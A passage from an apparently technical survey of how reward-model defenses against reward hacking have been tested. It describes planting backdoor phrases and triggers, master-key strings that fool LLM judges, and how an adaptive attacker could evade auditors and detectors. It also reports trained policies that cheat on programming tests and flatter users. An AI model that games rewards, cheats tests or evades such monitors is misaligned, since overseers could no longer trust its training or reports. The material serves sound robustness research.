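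They applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, six of which Tramèr and colleagues had already broken. Eleven evaluations failed. In the most extreme case, the original attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images because a programming mistake let some of the classifier's internal statistics change during the attack. With the mistake corrected and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack passed the test on every image and reduced the defense's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

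A defense with a detector needs two versions of the test. The attack must find an error that the detector accepts in the normal version and one that it rejects in the inverted version. The inverted version exposes attacks that ignore the detector. The original attack on one such defense scored 0.26 on the normal version and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack scored 0.99 and lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

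### Known errors in language models

Brute force can establish that errors exist without changing the model. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used it on GPT-2, an early language model. After the word "Barack", GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack", the next token is likely to be a closing bracket. For many such prompts, they tried every short sequence of preceding tokens, or a million random ones where there were too many to try. They selected continuations that only about one sequence in a million produced, then tested whether two leading white-box attacks could find a sequence that worked.

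The ARCA attack solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. A new random search would solve about 63%, but it would need a million runs of the model for each case.

The test showed that the two attacks were too weak to establish that a model is robust. In an earlier experiment, they had made Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid harmful output, produce toxic text in at most 8% of cases. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues conjectured that better attacks would succeed against such models, and GCG, an attack published the same year, found prompts that elicit harmful output.

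A reward model allows a small version of this experiment. The tester adds each of about 128,000 vocabulary tokens, one at a time, to the end of a rejected response and scores the result. Any token that lifts the score above that of the chosen response is a natural error, since one extra token can hardly turn a bad answer into a good one. The tester can then check whether an attack that can score only 5,000 responses finds any of these tokens. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) comes with trained reward models and public code for running an exhaustive token search on them. Adding two tokens would give about 16 billion combinations, so finding longer exploits requires another method.

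### A planted phrase for reward models

Suppose a team has trained a policy against its new reward model $R$, found no reward hacking, and claims that the model is robust. To test the attack behind this claim, a tester can make a copy $\tilde R$ that adds a fixed bonus $b$ whenever a rare, harmless phrase $p$ occurs in the response:

$$\tilde R(x,y) \approx R(x,y) + b\cdot \mathbf{1}[\,p \text{ occurs in } y\,]$$

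The phrase could be "as the ferry timetable shows". The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a phrase that is missing from the preference data but that the starting policy occasionally writes, say once in 10,000 responses.
2. Train the copy on pairs of responses that differ only in the phrase. The version with the phrase should score $b$ points higher, and all other scores should stay the same. Include near misses such as "as the train timetable shows", which earn no bonus.
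3. Check on new prompts that the bonus is close to $b$ and that accuracy on ordinary preference pairs hasn't changed.
4. Have someone who knows neither the phrase nor the original reward model run the attack, with the settings and budget of the original evaluation.
5. As a control, score the same number of responses from the untrained starting policy.
6. Remove the phrase from each successful response and score it again, to see whether the bonus caused the success.

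A successful attack is easy to recognize because the phrase doesn't improve any answer. If a rejected response scores −1.0 and the chosen one 1.5, a bonus of 4 lifts the rejected response to 3.0, above the chosen one, although the answer is no better than before.

The size of the bonus has to suit the KL penalty. Let $q$ be the probability that the starting policy writes the phrase, and assume that it appears equally often in good and bad responses. From the exact solution of the penalized objective, the best possible policy uses the phrase in this share of its responses:

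$$\frac{q\,e^{b/\beta}}{1-q+q\,e^{b/\beta}}$$

With $q = 1/10{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of 1 point leads to the phrase in 69% of responses, but a bonus of 0.5 leads to it in only 1.5%. Even a perfect search would rarely produce the phrase with the smaller bonus, so the phrase's absence would show that the penalty prevents this exploit and wouldn't count against the search.

The phrase must also be common enough for the policy to generate it during training. If training starts with eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts, a phrase that appears in one of every 10,000 responses will turn up about eight times, and reinforcement learning can then make it more frequent. A phrase that appears in one of every ten million would almost certainly not turn up. In the control, eight samples per prompt would contain the more common phrase on only 0.08% of prompts, so an attack that succeeds on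 most prompts clearly does better than chance.

A planted five-token phrase that earns its bonus only when complete is a poor test of attacks that swap tokens, because they would have to search about $10^{25}$ combinations with no sign of progress. The tester could instead plant a single token, or award part of the bonus for part of the phrase.

A tester could save effort by adding the bonus for the phrase with a line of code instead of training it into the model. This works for attacks that see only scores, but HotFlip would get no gradient toward the phrase, so the tester would learn nothing from its failure. For gradient-based attacks, the tester should train the bonus into the model and change as few layers as possible, so that the copy obstructs the attack as the original does. If the defense uses the lowest score from several reward models, every model needs the bonus, or taking the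 minimum would remove it.

The test could also measure a blind spot of Adv-RM, which rewards its attacker with the target's score minus about ten times another reward model's score. The phrase raises the attacker's reward if only the target has the bonus, but if both models have the same bonus $b$, the phrase adds $b$ and subtracts about $10b$, so training would steer the attacker away from it.

### Reading a pass or a failure

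If an attack misses the planted phrase under fair conditions, its failure to find errors in the original reward model is weak evidence of robustness. The failed test doesn't show that the reward model is easy to exploit, and it doesn't invalidate errors that an attack has already found. Zimmermann and colleagues report that the improved attacks broke four defenses but still failed their test.

Passing is only a minimum requirement, and two flawed evaluations passed the image test. In one, the attack tried to change the classifier's prediction even when it was already wrong, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The test couldn't reveal this fault because the classifiers it builds start with the right answer. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. The reward-model version could miss a similar mistake, such as a script that edits the chosen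 responses instead of the rejected ones, because the phrase would still raise their scores.

Planting an error in a model can leave traces that make the error unusually easy to find. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest with five language models, each trained to obey harmful requests when a secret string followed the question. A reward model graded how harmful the responses became. The two best of the twelve teams compared the models' token embeddings and looked for the tokens that had changed the most. For four of the models, this narrowed a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. One team recovered the string "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. Natural errors leave no such traces, so the person testing the reward model shouldn't have the original model for comparison.

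Natural errors can also be easier to find than planted ones, because there may be many of them. A search for a planted phrase has to find one exact wording, but if a reward model overrates length, the score rises with each sentence the search adds. In the same contest, the winning team found a string that shared no tokens with the planted one and made one model's answers more harmful (an average score of −7.09, compared with −5.18 for the planted string).

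A test that counted only exact matches would fail an attack that found a working trigger different from the planted one. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) includes a contest on code-writing models that measures both how closely a recovered trigger resembles the planted one and how well it works. For reward models, an attack should pass if it raises scores, whether or not it recovers the planted phrase. If it raises scores without the phrase, the tester should try the same responses on the original reward model. If they also work there, the defense itself has failed.

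A pass with one planted phrase is weak evidence about other kinds of exploit. A developer worried about gibberish or odd formatting should plant those too.

### Related checks on reward models

Several published experiments share parts of this design. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tests reward models for a bias toward the word "AI" by comparing responses that have similar content but differ in whether they include the word. Reward models built with three methods meant to make them robust, InfoRM, WARM and RRM, all favored the word, and the WARM model did so in 96.8% of comparisons. The experimenters knew which word to look for, so the result measures the bias but not how well a search would find it.

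The same paper shows why evaluators have to check the planted phrase on matched responses. When the content was similar, four other reward models tended to prefer the version without the word "AI". But in best-of-n sampling, they gave higher average scores to responses containing it, because those responses were better in other ways.

A test can use known natural biases instead of planted errors. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for discovering misleading patterns in text data. Without hints, the method found the familiar length and formatting patterns in RewardBench 2. This test used only preference data, not a reward model.

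*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) used automated search to select a reward function for a small reinforcement learning problem. It then planted a flaw in the task instead of the reward, adding an action that let the agent reset without penalty, and trained the agent again. This agent learned less than one trained on the task reward alone.

### Questions to ask of a robustness claim

1. What may the attacker know, change and spend, and who decides that a response is bad?
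2. Did anyone design an attack after the defense was final, and run it on the complete system?
3. Which of the attacks, and which kinds of text, played no part in training the reward model?
4. Does the attack's success level off before its budget runs out, and does that budget exceed what the reward model will face in use?
5. Does the same attack work on an undefended model and find a planted error?
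6. Do random sampling or a different kind of search find errors that the main attack missed?
7. Does the success rate count the best attack on each prompt, and did people check a sample of the successes?
8. Can outsiders get the reward model, the code and the attacking responses?

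## Which reward-model robustness claims were tested by an adaptive attack

Researchers have proposed many defenses against reward hacking since 2023. Most of the evidence for them comes from fixed sets of test responses or from ordinary policy training, neither of which targets the weak points of a particular defense. A defense that has passed only such tests may still be robust, so it should be classified as not yet attacked rather than broken.

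### Ensembles and averaged weights

An ensemble consists of several reward models trained on the same preferences but with different random settings. The models should agree on familiar responses and disagree on unusual ones. The developer therefore uses the average of the $K$ scores, often minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$R_{\text{ens}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k(x,y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{std}\big(R_1(x,y),\dots,R_K(x,y)\big)$$

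Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. studied ensembles in 2023. Bukharin et al. summarize this early work as showing that ensembles slowed reward hacking without preventing it. Eisenstein et al. make the same claim in their title, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Bukharin and colleagues later measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and the gold reward, and their results suggest why the penalty helps so little. On ordinary responses from the starting policy, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement was almost useless for predicting quality. On responses from their attacking policy, Adv-RM, it was −0.70. The penalty may therefore add noise to ordinary training and become useful only when responses are already very unusual.

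Adv-RM's exploits would be a poor test of an ensemble, because the attack searches for responses that one model overrates and another scores very low. If the two scores are 0.8 and −3, their mean is −1.1 and their standard deviation is 1.9. With $\lambda = 1$, the ensemble scores the response −3.0, which gives a policy no incentive to produce it. An attack fitted to the ensemble would instead search for errors that all the models share, by maximizing $R_{\text{ens}}$ and using a judge outside the ensemble to check that the response is bad.

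Shared errors are also the main worry about WARM, which Ramé and others proposed in 2024. WARM averages the weights of several reward models instead of their scores, producing a single network that takes no more compute to run than one model. Averaging can cancel errors that differ between the models, but it keeps a bias that they all learned from the same data. *Alignment Tampering* found a WARM model's bias toward the word "AI" without any search. A search would be easy to set up, since the averaged network has ordinary gradients and HotFlip or an attacking policy could target it directly.

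### Removing length and other artifacts

ODIN, a 2024 method, deals with one known exploit, excessive length. Its reward model outputs one score for quality and one for length. Training pushes the correlation between the quality score and word count toward zero, and the policy then trains on the quality score alone.

A policy could still exploit length even if the quality score has zero correlation with length over a whole data set. The score might rise with length on programming questions and fall with length in casual conversation, and the two effects could cancel out. A policy sees the prompt before it answers, so it could learn to pad only its programming answers. An attack designed for ODIN would search for such groups of prompts, or for exploits unrelated to length.

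Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, aimed at all artifacts that don't depend on the prompt, including bold type, emojis and stock phrases. They point out that if 80% of the preferred responses in a data set are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. To remove this shortcut, they add responses to other prompts. Each original comparison gets four of these, two that annotators had preferred and two that they had rejected. The reward model learns two rules:

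- Each of the two original responses beats each of the four unrelated ones, which adds eight comparisons.
- Any two unrelated responses tie, which adds six more.

A long response to the wrong question now loses to a short response to the right one, so length alone no longer predicts the winner. Liu and colleagues use a causal diagram to argue that this training stops prompt-independent artifacts from influencing the predicted preference. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. They also trained policies by direct preference optimization (DPO), and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a public benchmark, rose from 33.46% to 52.49%.

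Tamber and colleagues write that the RRM paper evaluates neither adversarial robustness nor effectiveness in later RLHF. The first claim is consistent with Liu and colleagues' list of contributions, which includes no attack. The second is true only in a narrow sense, because the paper does report policies trained using DPO with the help of the new reward model. But DPO learns from a set of labeled pairs and doesn't keep querying the reward model for higher scores, so the policy has less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors than it would in reinforcement learning.

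Bukharin and colleagues partly tested RRM under optimization when they used it as a baseline for reinforcement learning, where it did well. They also tried RRM's unrelated responses as an attack on a conventionally trained reward model. None succeeded on the 128 test prompts, so withstanding these responses is not evidence that a defense works. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which proposes a competing method, compares RRM with its own reward models on fixed edits to prompts and responses.

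An adaptive attack on RRM would target weaknesses that its extra training doesn't address. That training ranks every response that belongs to the prompt above every response that doesn't, so the added examples never show a relevant but worthless answer. An attacker could start with responses that repeat the prompt, the exploit that Adv-RM found in one public reward model.

### Paraphrases and master keys

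Two defenses from 2025 try to make scores insensitive to superficial changes. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 28 ways to change a prompt or response without changing which response is better. Some add quotation marks or typos. Another appends the comment "# bad" to every line of a correct program and "# good" to every line of an incorrect one. The team then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase.

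The accuracy lost through these changes shrank in all four parts of the benchmark, although the model had trained only on paraphrases. For the part called Chat Hard, the drop fell from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points. The drop alone gives too favorable a picture, however, because the new model was also less accurate on the unchanged texts:

| Part of the benchmark | Standard model: original texts | Standard model: changed texts | Paraphrase-trained: original texts | Paraphrase-trained: changed texts |
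|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On three parts, the paraphrase-trained model scored three to four points higher than the standard model on the changed texts. On the safety part, it scored lower than the standard model on both the original and the changed texts, and its score dropped less only because it started lower.

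Wu and colleagues write that people designed all the benchmark's changes by hand, without reference to any particular model. They expect learned, targeted changes to do more damage. Tamber and colleagues are therefore right that the work doesn't examine transfer to such adversarial attacks. They also say that it doesn't study RLHF, but Wu and colleagues report in their abstract that reward models trained this way led to better outputs when used for alignment, winning up to 59% of comparisons with a standard reward model.

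When Tamber and colleagues trained their own version with paraphrases from another language model, their editing attacks still succeeded nearly every time, as expected, and stronger training hardly mattered. The rank correlation between training strength and the number of edits an attack needed was between 0.01 and 0.14, where 1 would mean that stronger training always increased the number of edits. For training on scrambled text, it was between 0.67 and 0.92. This is evidence against the idea that paraphrase training protects against search-based attacks, though Wu and colleagues never claimed that it did.

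The other defense is for language models that judge whether an answer is correct. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that these judges often accept "master keys", responses with almost no content. GPT-4o accepted punctuation such as a single colon up to 35% of the time. The paper's retrained judges, called Master-RMs, accepted ten master keys at a rate near 0%, and the paper describes them as "consistently immune to all attacks".

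"All attacks" here means ten fixed strings. Testing on them can show that the retraining worked against those strings, but an attacker would search for others, for instance by trying every token in the vocabulary as an answer and extending the best ones. *AdvJudge-Zero* later applied a broadly similar search to judges and listed short sequences, many of them fragments of code and formatting, that can reverse a yes-or-no decision.

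### Compressing what the reward model sees

*InfoRM* (2024) takes its method from information theory. An encoder turns the prompt and response into a compressed representation $Z$, from which a second network predicts the reward. In outline, training maximizes

$$I(Z;\text{preference}) - \beta\, I(Z;\text{text})$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first term keeps what helps to predict preferences, and the second discards other details of the text. If length predicts preferences in the training data, though, the first term rewards the encoder for keeping it.

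The follow-up paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), uses the compressed representation to detect reward hacking. It measures how far a response lies from the starting policy's responses, whose representations have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

If a representation were a single number, this Mahalanobis distance would be the number of standard deviations from the mean. Responses that GPT-4 had identified as hacked had much larger distances than the starting policy's responses or normal RLHF responses.

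That separation describes the hacked responses of an ordinary policy. An adaptive attacker would maximize the reward minus a multiple of the distance $D$, which would favor exploits close to the starting policy's responses. The same problem arises if the developer subtracts the distance from the training reward as a penalty, because training then favors nearby exploits.

### Older defenses under the same policy training

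*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* compares several of these defenses by training policies against each one with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It measures how often the policy gave in to a user who disputed a correct answer, how long its summaries were, and how often it cheated on programming tests. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

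| Training | Gives in to user | Helpfulness | Length in tokens | Cheats on tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| ODIN | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 | 38.2% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% |
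| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

All the defenses reduced hacking, but none of the older ones stopped it. ODIN removed three quarters of the growth in length, as intended. It also made the policy less likely to give in to users, although it wasn't designed to reduce flattery. The policy may have learned less, which would also explain why its helpfulness was 12 points lower than with plain PPO. The ensemble and InfoRM show the same pattern. Of the older defenses, only Adv-RM beat the KL penalty on both flattery and helpfulness.

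As is common with baselines, the people who ran the comparison had less reason to tune these defenses than the one they were promoting.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

In the defense in the last row, ARA for short, the attacking policy (the Hacker) tries to evade the detector (the Auditor). From the reward model's internal representation of a response, the Auditor computes a confidence $A$ between 0 and 1 that the response is genuinely good. The Hacker learns to maximize

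$$R(x,y) + 0.5\,\log A(x,y) - 0.1\,\mathrm{KL}$$

A response with a confidence of 0.21 loses 0.78 points through the middle term, and one with a confidence of 0.89 loses only 0.06.

The Auditor needs examples of exploits, and a high-scoring response from the Hacker may simply be good. The developers therefore combine two measurements. $G$ is how far the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. $C$ is the cosine between two directions in the reward model's internal representation, one from the rejected response to the preferred one and the other from the rejected response to the Hacker's. The Auditor learns from responses with a high value of

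$$S = (1-C)\,G$$

If the preferred, rejected and Hacker's responses score 2, 0 and 5, then $G = 1.5$. With $C = 0.2$, $S$ is 1.2 and the Hacker's response is probably an exploit. With $C = 0.95$, the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred one does, so $S$ is only 0.08.

The Hacker and the Auditor train in turns. After a warm-up, the Auditor learns only while the Hacker is fooling it, so the Hacker has time to catch up. The developers then freeze the Auditor and train the final policy on the gated reward $R \cdot A^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. At $\gamma = 2$, a response with a confidence $A$ of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with 0.21 keeps 4%.

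The paper reports no new Hacker trained after the Auditor was frozen. The original Hacker attacked an Auditor that kept changing as it learned from the Hacker's successes. The developers argue that an Auditor trained against deliberate evasion can withstand "the milder exploitation pressures of standard policy optimization". This argument is reasonable for ordinary training, and the results support it for the policies tested, but it doesn't support a claim about attackers in general.

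The final policy does train against the frozen Auditor, because the gate is part of its reward. But the paper's ablation suggests that this is a weak attack. When the developers trained the Hacker on the gated reward instead of the formula above, its yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44. Good answers also earn a high gated reward, so the Hacker drifted toward writing them. The final policy can also earn reward more easily by writing good answers than by fooling the Auditor, which is desirable in training but makes the policy a poor test of the Auditor.

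Even under this weak attack, the final policy cheated on 18.4% of programming tasks. That is far less than the 56.9% under plain PPO, but nearly five times the starting rate. Either the policy found exploits that the Auditor missed, or the gate did not fully discourage those that the Auditor recognized.

The developers also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's responses without using an Auditor. The resulting policy cheated on 32.3% of tasks. They describe the retrained reward model as a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, whereas the Auditor works continuously. The Auditor examines every response, but like the retrained reward model it is frozen, so it can't adapt to exploits that appear during policy training.

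How well the Auditor detects exploits depends strongly on the test set. In one test, it wrongly flagged or missed between 4 and 9% of responses, depending on the task. Elsewhere the paper reports an average AUC of 0.82, which is the probability that a randomly chosen genuine response gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen exploit. For flattery, the first test's error rates of 6.8% and 8.6% would imply an AUC of at least $0.932 \times 0.914$, or 0.85, so the 0.82 must come from different responses that were harder to tell apart.

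Exploits of a kind the Auditor was not trained on are even harder to detect. An Auditor trained only on examples of flattery detected cheating on programming tests with an AUC of 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5.

One test targeted a suspected weakness of the finished design, that the Auditor might have learned only to check the direction $C$ that helped to select its training examples. The developers assembled exploits with a high $C$ and genuine responses with a low $C$. The AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, so the Auditor had learned more than this shortcut. But the developers selected existing responses and didn't search for new ones that would fool the Auditor.

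The missing experiment would be fairly cheap, because the complete procedure takes about 72 hours on eight GPUs:

1. Freeze the Auditor and start a new Hacker from the original policy.
2. Train it with the evasion formula, and repeat with several weights for the evasion term and with a weaker KL penalty.
3. Confirm its exploits with hidden programming tests or known correct answers, so that neither the reward model nor the Auditor decides what counts as a success.
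4. Continue until longer training no longer produces more successes.

The paper varied the evasion weight from 0.1 to 1.0 when training the original Hacker. The Auditor's AUC leveled off at about 0.82 once the weight reached 0.5, so training against a more evasive Hacker no longer improved the Auditor by that measure. AUC doesn't measure how often a new Hacker would defeat the Auditor.

An attacker could also target the gate itself. At $\gamma = 2$ and typical confidences, an exploit has to score about 18 times as high as a genuine response to earn a higher reward. It cannot do this if scores run from 0 to 1, but it could if they have no upper limit. Negative scores would make the gate favor flagged responses, since a score of −2 would become about −0.09 for a flagged response and −1.58 for a genuine one. Bradley-Terry training leaves the zero point arbitrary, so anyone who uses the gate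 has to rescale the scores first.

Detectors of adversarial images have a poor record, beginning with the ten that Carlini and Wagner bypassed in 2017. The Auditor is better prepared than a detector trained only on attacks not designed to evade it. But it was trained only against its own Hacker, and a new Hacker might use a different attack.

### Repairing the reward after training

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with ARA, starts from a policy that has already learned to exploit its reward model. It compares this policy's responses with those of the policy before RLHF and trains a new network to tell them apart. The network's output approximates the reward that would explain the change in behavior. Across five known reward models, the output's rank correlation with the true score was between 0.81 and 0.89.

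They then split this reconstructed reward into interpretable parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each internal representation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The reward becomes a sum, with a fixed weight $\omega_i$ for each feature $f_i$:

$$\hat R(x,y) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + c$$

The method uses a few hundred examples of known exploits to find the features responsible for hacking. A feature is suspect if it adds to the reward of these examples and its average contribution to them is more than two standard deviations above its normal average. For example, a feature that normally contributes 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, is suspect if it averages more than 0.7 on the exploits. The suspect features together form the hacking part of the reward, which the developer can remove or subtract before further training.

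The hacking part distinguished hacked from normal responses with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91. The abstract claims a precision above 90%, meaning that more than nine in ten flagged responses were hacked. The average precision over all thresholds was lower, at 0.78 to 0.84, so the claim can hold only at some thresholds.

In a synthetic test, after further training on the best version of the repaired reward, the gap between the proxy and gold rewards fell from 1.86 to 0.41, and the gold reward rose from 3.52 to 4.38. InfoRM reached a gap of 1.08 and a gold reward of 3.95 in the same comparison. In another test, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%.

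Beigi and colleagues do not report training an attacker to evade the detector. The exploits in the detection test came from policies that had finished training before the detector existed. Further training on the repaired reward applies some optimization pressure, but a KL penalty keeps the policy close to where it started.

An adaptive attacker would collect reward from features that aren't on the suspect list. Twenty such features that each add 0.3 would raise the score by 6 points without changing the hacking part. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs labeled examples and so presupposes some idea of what hacking looks like. They present it as a tool for auditing after training, not for prevention. Given that narrower claim, the lack of an evasion test is a smaller omission than it is for ARA, whose Auditor stays in place while a policy trains.

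*HARVE* (2026) applies a similar idea directly to the reward model, without retraining it. The final score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's last internal representation $h$, with weights $w$. From pairs of good and hacked responses, the method finds directions in $h$ associated with hacking and removes them from the weights. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions, the new weights are

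$$w' = w - UU^\top w$$

Suppose $h$ had only two numbers, one for accuracy and one for padding, weighted 1.0 and 0.8 in the score. A padded answer with values (0.2, 3) scores 2.6, while a good answer with values (1.5, 0.5) scores 1.9. Removing the padding direction lowers the padded answer's score to 0.2 and the good answer's to 1.5.

The paper's benchmark uses 1,203 matched pairs to measure resistance to 13 known patterns of reward hacking. Across eight reward models, the edit improved robustness on this benchmark more than fine-tuning did. But an attack fitted to the edited model would search for high values of $w'^\top h$, which no longer depends on the removed directions, so it would find whichever exploits use the remaining directions.

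### The claims side by side

In the table, "open" means that none of the listed tests was an attack fitted to the finished defense. It doesn't mean that the defense fails.

| Defense | Test and budget | Who ran it | Fitted to the finished defense? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembles | Policy training, runs of ordinary length | Other groups | No | Open; hacking slows but continues |
| WARM | Matched responses with and without one word | Another group | No | Open; strong bias found |
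| ODIN | Policy training, runs of ordinary length | Another group | No | Open |
| RRM | DPO; reinforcement learning | Designers; Bukharin and colleagues | No | Open |
| Paraphrase training | 28 fixed changes; edits for up to 512 steps | Wu and colleagues; Tamber and colleagues on their own version | Search ran on the finished model, with no special design | Fails against search, which the original claim didn't cover |
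| InfoRM | Policy training, runs of ordinary length | Another group | No | Open |
| Master-RMs | Ten fixed strings | Designers | No | Open; holds against the ten |
| Adv-RM's hardened models | Attacker retrained against each new model, with a fixed recipe | Designers | Partly: new attacker, same method | Holds against its own attack; open for others |
| Combined training | Edits for up to 512 steps | Tamber and colleagues | Search ran on the finished model, with no special design | Fails against masked-model swaps (97.0%) |
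| ARA | Policy training on the gated reward; exploits selected to mislead the Auditor | Designers | Partly: no new Hacker against the frozen Auditor | Open; hacking falls under ordinary training |
| IR³ | Labeled exploits; further training on the repaired reward | Designers | No | Open |
| HARVE | 1,203 matched pairs | Designers | No | Open |
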